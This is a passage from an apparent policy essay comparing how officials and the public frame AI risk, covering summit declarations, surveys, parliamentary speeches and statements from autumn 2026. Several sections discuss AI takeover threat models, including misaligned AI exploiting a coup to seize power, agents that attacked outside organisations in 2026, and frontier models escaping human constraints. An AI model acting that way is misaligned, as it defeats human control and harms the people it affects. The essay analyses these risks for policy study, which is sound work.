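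An official who holds the political framing might think the secrecy is the worst part. A small group would have sole use of the strongest model, and courts and legislators wouldn't know what it could do. This official would delay training until outsiders could inspect the model and no single person could decide how to use it. Expecting a more powerful model strengthens both the military reason to get it first and the political reason to keep it away from a group that nobody can check.

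Either official could also reach the opposite conclusion. An official who expects a rival to sabotage the project might favour a delay for military reasons, and one worried about concentrated power might distrust a delay that the leading company had designed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Rules that only rich companies could afford to follow would favour Anthropic, though a delay that applied equally to everyone might not.

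Although the European panel worried a good deal about concentrated power, it did not clearly favour holding back the most powerful models. Asked how desirable it would be for safety concerns to lead to severe limits on larger and more capable models, the panel gave an average answer of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral.

### What if the rival is less careful?

The best objection to a unilateral delay is that it might give the lead to a state that takes fewer precautions. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, so he wants democratic countries to coordinate and the United States to keep its lead while they seek a wider agreement.

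Suppose training the model now carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and waiting would cut this to 4 per cent. Suppose also that a careless rival would run a 16 per cent risk if it got there first. If x is the chance that waiting lets the rival win, the overall risk after a delay is

4 × (1 − x) + 16 × x = 4 + 12x per cent

Waiting is safer as long as x is below one-half. These numbers are invented and cover only the risk of losing control. An official who also feared living under the rival's domination would need x to be smaller before choosing to wait.

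The objection is strong if the rival is close behind and clearly more reckless, but neither is certain. Followers make some of their progress by copying the leader, so delaying the leader might slow them too. Recklessness is also hard to compare. American companies built the agents that attacked outside organisations in 2026. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) found experts in both countries publicly worrying about AI that escapes human control, though this doesn't prove that laboratories in either country are careful.

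In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Supporters of racing need a good answer, because they are counting on AI that is powerful enough to defeat a rival and still obeys its owner, and the incidents of 2026 give little reason to assume that it would obey.

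### Separate disasters that feed one another

The political and military framings fit together well as accounts of what might go wrong, but they compete when an official has to choose what to do first. Fear of a foreign rival gives governments a reason to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and keep their work secret. Exemptions and secrecy make it easier for a few people to gather power. Racing the rival also leaves less time to make AI safe.

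A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI with the army and the police, and they would remove the officials who might have noticed something wrong. If the AI had goals of its own, it could help the plotters seize power and then take it from them.

Solving alignment would not solve the political problem and could make it worse, because AI that reliably follows orders is what a coup leader needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by a small group, preventive war, accumulating harms and gradual disempowerment. Alignment by itself removes only the first.

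As with the seized state described earlier, a coup or a conquest would leave some humans able to correct the AI, so humanity as a whole would not have lost control. But AI could close off some of the usual ways to remove a tyrant. Generals can't depose a ruler whose army is automated, and no foreign country could help if one state dominated the world. The difference between AI that obeys a tyrant and AI that obeys nobody still matters for later generations, because a human ruler can hand power back, though people living under such a regime might see little difference.

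War is more clearly a separate danger. Two nuclear powers that each feared what the other was building could go to war and kill hundreds of millions of people, even if every AI system involved obeyed its orders. Better alignment would not prevent that war, but an inspection agreement might.

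## Does one kind of AI fear crowd out another?

Officials have to choose which danger to deal with first, and the public may only be able to worry about one AI danger at a time. Critics of the existential framing argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Many supporters of this *distraction argument* add that the distraction suits AI companies. Critics of the economic framing complain that talk of jobs makes loss of control sound like an ordinary policy problem.

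### Who gains from talk of extinction?

O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, makes the fullest version of the distraction argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine. He describes executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity and then insist on building it before somebody less responsible does. In his account, the warning becomes a reason to give their companies money and leave them alone. Meanwhile, he argues, people overlook Amazon warehouse workers who already have software dictating their movements, and badly paid moderators who look at violent images so that AI can learn to filter them out. He thinks this affects universities too, where young researchers see more money and prestige in studying superintelligence than in studying present harms.

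In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies instead point to a future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones who can prevent the catastrophe. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them then paused.

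One weakness of the comparison with tobacco is that cigarette companies wanted governments to do nothing, and doubt about the harm was a good excuse for that. A company that says its product might kill everyone gives governments a reason to act. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls such warnings a risky strategy because they would probably lead to more regulation. The March 2023 letter is also poor evidence of an industry plan, since a non-profit wrote it and its questions covered jobs as well as loss of control.

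Companies may still benefit from some talk of extinction, even if it doesn't draw attention away from present harms. A warning can also be true when the person giving it makes money from it.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argues that fear of an AI apocalypse distracts from more immediate threats, but he does not accuse anyone of causing the distraction deliberately. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he said that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but that a thousand other worrying things were already going to happen, including the effect on jobs. He wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and fears that nobody will discuss such policies if the panic is about everyone dying. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear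 but AI fear itself*, similarly warns that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss the risk of economic or social destabilisation.

Mollick asks for more attention to jobs. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* went further and told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That advice depends much more than Mollick's request does on the assumption that the two subjects compete for attention.

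### The opposite complaint

A government that sees AI as the latest machine to replace workers will probably respond as governments did to earlier machines, by watching employment figures, helping people who lose their jobs, and changing policies that don't work. All of this happens after the harm has begun. Swoboda and colleagues argue that treating AI as just another technology ignores the possibility that humanity would get only one chance to respond correctly if a superintelligent system posed an existential risk.

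Senator Blumenthal took Sam Altman's warning about extinction to be about jobs, which is a small example of what worries people who make this complaint.

Some campaigners nevertheless want to talk about jobs more. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the warnings that refers to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people.

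This may be good advice for attracting supporters to a campaign, but those supporters might not share its goals. Someone who joins because she fears losing her job could be satisfied with a retraining grant, which would do nothing about a system that resists being switched off. But worry about jobs can also lead people to think about control, as it did for Jess Whittlestone and Katja Grace.

### What happens when people read about extinction?

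The best direct test of the distraction argument comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

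Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question might mix up likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

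| What people rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
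| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably pass by luck even if the headlines had no effect. They adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for this.

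Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The reading did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates went up, although only one increase was statistically clear.

The exception is Study 2's fall of 0.42 points, which the distraction argument predicts and which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic could reasonably call it a warning sign if it were the only result. But Study 3 used the same question with a larger sample, 4,800 people instead of 3,000, and found a slight rise.

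Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction would have a greater impact than biased software, so many participants were probably not taking the scale literally.

The experiment has an important limitation as a test of distraction. People in the extinction group read five headlines that the control group didn't, but those headlines didn't replace any others. A newspaper's front page has limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about warehouse workers. The questionnaire also named the immediate harms, which reminded everyone of them. In ordinary life, distraction might mean that people never hear about a harm, which this experiment couldn't detect.

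Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not legislative time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the title of her paper with Gilardi, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

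The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further. It accepts that one worry sometimes displaces another, but it recommends assuming that claims of displacement are false and cites this experiment as support. That is a fair assumption about what readers feel, but a much less safe one about anything with a fixed budget.

The opposite complaint remains largely untested. Results from the group that read about immediate harms could have shown whether such headlines make people less afraid of extinction, but the article's main text reports only the effects of the extinction headlines. Even that comparison would not have isolated the effect of talking about jobs, because the immediate harms also included bias and misinformation.

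### Budgets and careers

Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers, examined the argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. Critics say the distraction comes from four effects of such talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who favour self-regulation, companies that steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians who legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

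Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries too. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about present harms, which can damage their brands. For example, Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

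Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, partly because interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. But that interest might have grown even faster without talk of extinction, and a graph of internet searches can't show whether it would have. The paper therefore provides better evidence that critics have not proved their case than that they are wrong. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

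They do concede some trade-offs. A developer worried about present harms might spend money on removing biased and toxic material from training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. A grant for studying whether AI deceives its evaluators can't also pay for a study of warehouse software. O'Sullivan's claim about universities is therefore more plausible than a claim about readers' feelings, though he gives no figures for how many researchers or how much money has moved.

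Both complaints could be correct, each about a different government office. Testing this would require comparing budgets, staff and meeting agendas over several years, including money that would otherwise have gone to neither subject.

### Do 3 per cent or 73 per cent fear extinction?

People on both sides use surveys to argue that the other side gets too much attention. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3 per cent named an existential threat. Yet Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

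The two surveys used very different questions, so they don't establish that the public fears something experts dismiss. When pollsters ask the same people different questions, the answers change almost as much as they do between the two surveys.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | What worries you most about AI? (in their own words) | 3.4% existential risk, 7.1% jobs |
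| US adults, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| The same US adults | Which worries you more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it by themselves? | 52% people, 33% AI agents |
| US voters, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| The same US voters | What are your two most important issues? | 6% AI |

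The researchers had to name, without prompting, the danger that worried them most. The American adults were responding to a danger the pollster named, and they could be concerned about others too. The Quinnipiac question also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could easily agree with that.

A single researcher could therefore belong to both the 97 per cent and the 73 per cent. Suppose she thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to put many people out of work. She might tell the London team that she worries most about jobs, and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher also gave a 5 per cent probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

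Karanam's categories also make fear of losing control look smaller than it is. They separate "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) from existential risk. Together, the three make up at most 8.4 per cent, because some answers may fall under more than one heading. Jobs and inequality together make up at most 10.9 per cent. By this measure, researchers worried about economic harm only slightly more often than about losing control, and far more of them worried about people misusing AI.

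The results differ again when people choose from a list. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and 21.6 per cent chose dangerous AI capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so no single fear dominated. The risk of inequality and unemployment did not make the top five, although specialists in the same study had rated it among the five risks most likely to be catastrophic.

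Wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference between researchers and the public. The London team published its results in autumn 2025, before the incidents and warnings of 2026, while Quinnipiac polled people just after them. Researchers may also have good reasons to be less afraid. Nobody can say how much each factor matters until someone asks both groups the same question at the same time.

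Other American polls show how much the form of a question matters. In The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, far more than the 27 per cent who called extinction likely. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI. When the pollster Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent took it and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so wording affects how many people report concern more than it affects which view is more common.

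The most useful result for the dispute about distraction comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not rank it among their two most important issues. Only about 2 per cent thought extinction was likely and did rank it there. If so few people rank AI of any kind near the top, fear of extinction can hardly have displaced concern about AI's effect on jobs. Both concerns have to compete with voters' other issues. However, the poll came before the incidents of July to September, and The Argument expects that opinion could move quickly once a danger affects people's own lives.

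### Why the two fears might rise together

Many people hold both fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans were also concerned about AI taking jobs.

The September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree* covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The paper uses several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then pairs optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments diverged. The table shows which kinds of premise caused the disagreements, excluding premises that depended on a deeper one.

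| Source of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. In both debates, then, people mostly agree about what is desirable and disagree about what AI will do.

The main causal question about extinction is whether developers can anticipate and control what they build. Pessimists argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, or that the technology will outpace human oversight. Optimists answer that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually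 and people to develop defences as they go, much as they built spam filters to block unwanted email.

Guests disagree about whether new jobs will replace the old ones, as they did after earlier machines, or whether AI will break the pattern because it can also do the thinking. Other pessimists accept that society will gain on average but expect the gains to go to a few people. For example, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but Dalio doubts that the resulting inequality will correct itself.

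The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and the method can identify which premises conflict but not who is right. Still, LeCun and the optimists about jobs both expect AI to follow a familiar historical pattern, so anything that convinced people AI was unlike earlier technology could increase both fears. The first of Hoes and Gilardi's studies gives this some support, since the extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

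The link is far from automatic, because someone could expect AI to take nearly every job and still trust developers to keep it obedient.

*Why They Disagree* warns that disputes about causes and forecasts could harden into disputes about identity, which are much harder to settle with evidence. This may already be happening with fear of extinction in the United States. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Liberals may have found the new evidence more convincing. But if people start choosing their AI fears to match their politics, a campaigner who wins over one party could lose support in the other.

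## Which framing have governments followed, and why?

Few voters rank AI among their most important issues, so governments have been fairly free to choose which danger to act on. In 2023 they jointly warned of catastrophe and loss of control. By early 2026 they had dropped these warnings from their joint statements but hadn't replaced them with warnings about lost jobs. The statements were mostly about growth and making AI systems secure. In autumn 2026, some leaders began to talk about control again.

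### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI, and each ended with a joint declaration. The table shows how often the words "risk" and "safety" appear in the four texts. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude the documents' titles.

| Summit | Who signed | "Risk" | "Safety" | Human control of AI | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
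| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | "Issues of control", twice | Employment, in a list of areas where people already use AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 4 | Nothing | One of six priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Skills and retraining |

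*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The United States and China both signed it. This is as close as governments have collectively come to the existential framing, though the declaration doesn't mention extinction, and the signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

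Six months later, a smaller group of leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity inter-related goals in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported new AI safety institutes but did not mention catastrophe or control. The next day, ministers in Seoul issued a separate statement that did discuss AI evading human oversight, so the change in framing was less abrupt than the leaders' text alone suggests.

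The economic framing was most successful in Paris, where participants in the AI Action Summit (2025) made the future of work a priority, agreed to avoid market concentration, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The only risk they named was to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and hear. They wrote optimistically about labour markets, encouraging AI that "positively shapes" them rather than warning that AI might ruin them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement.

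CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, correctly reported that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". The text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration that an Indian embassy published also doesn't contain "safe" or "harm", but it contains "voluntary" ten times. The Bletchley declaration mentions risk 18 times. It is somewhat longer, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

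Governments used milder language about AI risk in New Delhi than they had at Bletchley Park. At Bletchley Park, they called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remained important.

Omitting a word doesn't prove that the New Delhi signatories ignored safety. They called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational", and making a system more robust is some of what others call safety work. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended the summit, describes panels on testing and a presentation of the new *International AI Safety Report*. But a system can be secure against hackers and still pursue the wrong goals, so "security" is a poor substitute for what the Bletchley signatories meant by control.

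The change probably comes partly from who signed. About three times as many governments endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, and large groups tend to agree on bland wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because the United States, Britain, China and the EU endorsed both.

Drafts of the later declarations give some idea of when the wording changed. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared an early version of the Paris text with the final one. Negotiators first promised "clear monitoring" of the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the earlier summits, but in the final text they only noted those commitments and cut a reference to the network of AI safety institutes. For New Delhi, a revised draft from 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contained neither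 "risk" nor "safety", so the words were not removed in the last days before the summit. Either delegates had removed them earlier or the Indian hosts never put them in.

### Not everyone was sorry

In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from safety rhetoric "focused on existential threats" and towards human rights, sustainability and especially the future of work. They wanted governments to go further, with antitrust measures, incentives for AI that makes workers more productive, and unions strong enough to influence how employers use it. But they thought the summit was a missed opportunity because the leading democracies couldn't agree on a common approach.

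The summit statements on workers allow a rough test of the distraction argument. If talk of extinction had been crowding out talk of jobs, jobs should have received more attention when it stopped. They did in Paris. A year later in New Delhi, the signatories took note of voluntary principles for retraining and a "playbook" on workforce development, but offered nothing for people who lose their jobs and can't find others. Most of the text was about spreading AI more widely. The hosts and the American government had also changed, so two summits can't settle the question, but warnings about control did not seem to be the main obstacle to discussing unemployment.

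Many poorer countries had good reasons to prefer the new agenda. Brookings attributes the shift partly to their wish to take part in AI and their fear of being shut out by costs, regulations or unsuitable systems. India, the first host from the Global South, let 300,000 people into an event that had begun as a closed meeting about risk. A government whose citizens can barely get access to AI might reasonably think a declaration about frontier models addresses somebody else's problem, although an AI takeover would also harm countries without AI companies.

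US Vice President JD Vance was pleased for a different reason. Hersey quotes him telling the Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Vance also promised AI that would raise wages and create jobs. Claire Fernandez, who runs the digital rights group EDRI, complained that the same summit had ignored AI's harm to people and the environment. She saw mainly investment and deregulation, although people who campaign about present harms might have expected to benefit when leaders stopped talking about the distant future.

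### What members of parliament propose

Diplomats write summit declarations to offend as few governments as possible, so what politicians say at home may be a better guide to their priorities. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work, and labelled what each speaker hoped for, feared and wanted done. The model wasn't given the speaker's party. For 538 speeches that a person had also read, the model's decision on whether the speech belonged in the sample matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time.

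| Proposed response to AI's effect on work | Share of mentions | Most common subject |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and adoption | 55.2% | Economic growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and protection of creative work |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support |

Political economists had generally expected the opposite. In the usual account, a new technology creates losers, and parties then argue about how to compensate them. Compensation here included unemployment insurance, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income, but speakers mentioned the main kinds only about 125 times in more than three years. Yet when they discussed AI as a threat to work, 53 per cent of what they said was about lost jobs and insecure incomes.

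The 2.3 per cent may understate how much politicians care about people who lose out. Most rich countries already have unemployment insurance, so politicians there don't need to propose it. The figure is still very low for a remedy that many economists would consider essential if AI replaced a large part of the workforce.

Parties differed most about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. About nine in ten speeches from the radical left that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic speakers called it an opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches. The radical right did too. This is surprising because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely than others to vote for it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Parties in government were also more positive about AI than parties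 in opposition, after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year.

None of this shows that parliaments worry more about jobs than about extinction, because Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction. Subtracting 5,317 from 19,411 leaves about 14,000 speeches, but those could be about anything from deepfakes to air defence, and some that the search found may not be about AI at all. The percentages in the table describe only how politicians respond to AI when they are already talking about work.

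AI and work is also a small subject in parliament, though a growing one. In 2023, 18 per cent of speeches about AI dealt with work, and by early 2026 the share was 34 per cent. Speeches about AI also became more common overall, so the subject rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of everything members said. The data end before the laboratory incidents of July to September, so they can't show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

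### What official documents cover

Researchers at MIT had a language model rate about 1,000 policy documents against a standard list of AI risks. The documents covered security weaknesses most often, along with governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. They gave some of the least coverage to the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power, environmental harm, the welfare of AI systems, and dangers that arise when AI systems interact.

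This suggests that governments have paid little attention to the political framing, since almost any account of an AI-enabled coup or an overly powerful company would fall under concentration of power. The result for jobs is less clear. "Devaluation" covers AI making human work and creativity worth less, but inequality and unemployment have a separate category, which was not among the five least covered. The categories for misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities were in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The mapping therefore doesn't show that officials prioritized economic harm over loss of control, or the reverse.

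The documents also don't represent the world's laws, since most came from the United States, the majority were federal, and many were only proposals. The MIT team found that the model tended to score a document too highly when it contained general language about governance. That might explain part of the high score for "governance failure", since a document can set up many committees and reporting duties without addressing what happens when they fail.

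American states have studied AI largely on their own. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study it and 18 had published reports. The paper scored how deeply each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in different parts of the economy. The committees acknowledged both but consistently gave more attention to the benefits, and they tended to discuss the risks briefly and vaguely.

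### Economic harm, or growth and security?

Governments now discuss AI mainly in economic terms, but that doesn't mean they have accepted the economic framing of its risks. A minister who promotes AI because it will raise output is worried about having too little of it, not about the damage it might do to the economy.

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, noticed that the 2025 statement on AI and prosperity by the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, did not contain the word "safety". It focused on electricity supply and the danger of "exclusion from today's technological revolution". Exclusion is an economic fear, but its remedy is faster adoption, whereas people who fear mass unemployment often want adoption to slow down or at least to come with protections. Two years earlier, the same governments had asked companies, in a code of conduct, to test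 whether models could copy themselves.

Governments have kept the security framing longer than the safety framing. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new duty to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation. NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted in its summary that this meant taking some risks. A government that fears hackers and foreign armies can pursue this kind of security without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

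The funding follows the same pattern. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its safety institute. In Paris, the European Commission announced a $206 billion investment plan, a quarter of it public money. That public share is roughly 400 times the British sum. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because a research institute costs much less than a data centre and governments don't always spend what they announce. Still, nobody proposed a fund close to that size for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or for research on controlling it.

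The framing governments have followed is therefore better called "growth and security" than "economic disruption". On this evidence, governments have given little attention since 2024 to people who worry about unemployment or to those who worry about extinction.

### Five announcements in the autumn of 2026

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the warnings from their employees, came just before a series of official statements about very powerful AI. These statements conflict with one another, and almost none are binding.

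| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | President Trump tells the UN that he will encourage "super intelligence" and rejects global control of it | Nothing |
| 29 September | Trump orders the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" | Federal agencies must change their wording |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | Coordination among federal agencies |
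| November | A Chinese Communist Party journal warns of a threat to human survival | Nothing |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, calls for lasting human control of AI | Nothing yet |

*Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump disliked the word "artificial" because it made the technology sound fake. He told the General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and said the United States had a large lead over China. Trump used the term as praise for products already on sale, while many researchers who worry about extinction think nobody should build superintelligence yet.

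A week later he made the new name official. The order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is legally binding and is the clearest instruction in the series, but it concerns vocabulary.

The Super Intelligence Force could matter more. In the announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. He didn't mention keeping models under control. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) lists safety among the force's aims, together with innovation and leadership. The force will have to decide what to do when these aims conflict, and the only guidance in the announcement was to put leadership first.

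Trump did not reject all oversight. According to *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he joked at a rally in Arizona in mid-October that super intelligence might in some cases become "too super", but conceded that such cases needed watching. This was three weeks after the UN speech, and he did not propose a way to watch them.

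The Chinese statement was much more direct. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials learn from party journals which ideas are acceptable, so the essay may make it easier to propose strict rules in China. But the essay isn't binding, and China had endorsed the New Delhi declaration nine months earlier.

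Burnham went furthest among heads of government. He told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports his fear that AI development could outpace human control. He wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

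The day before Burnham spoke, the heads of the AI Security Institute told him in a letter that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that companies were already using AI to build AI. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

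The institute had dropped "safety" from its name less than two years before, but its staff evidently went on studying control. That is a reason not to read too much into labels, including the word counts above. The change that would matter is a change in the law, which Burnham has not promised soon. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

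### Laws have followed a different course

Most of what governments have required is in their laws rather than their declarations. Legislators kept passing laws while the summits grew less cautious. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of one AI law in the American states in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Kraus lists 18 new laws in California alone, along with others in Texas and Utah. In Europe, the AI Act applies to the most capable models, and the code of practice that helps companies comply with it includes the definition of loss of control discussed earlier. That definition has more legal weight than anything in the Bletchley declaration, which was not binding.

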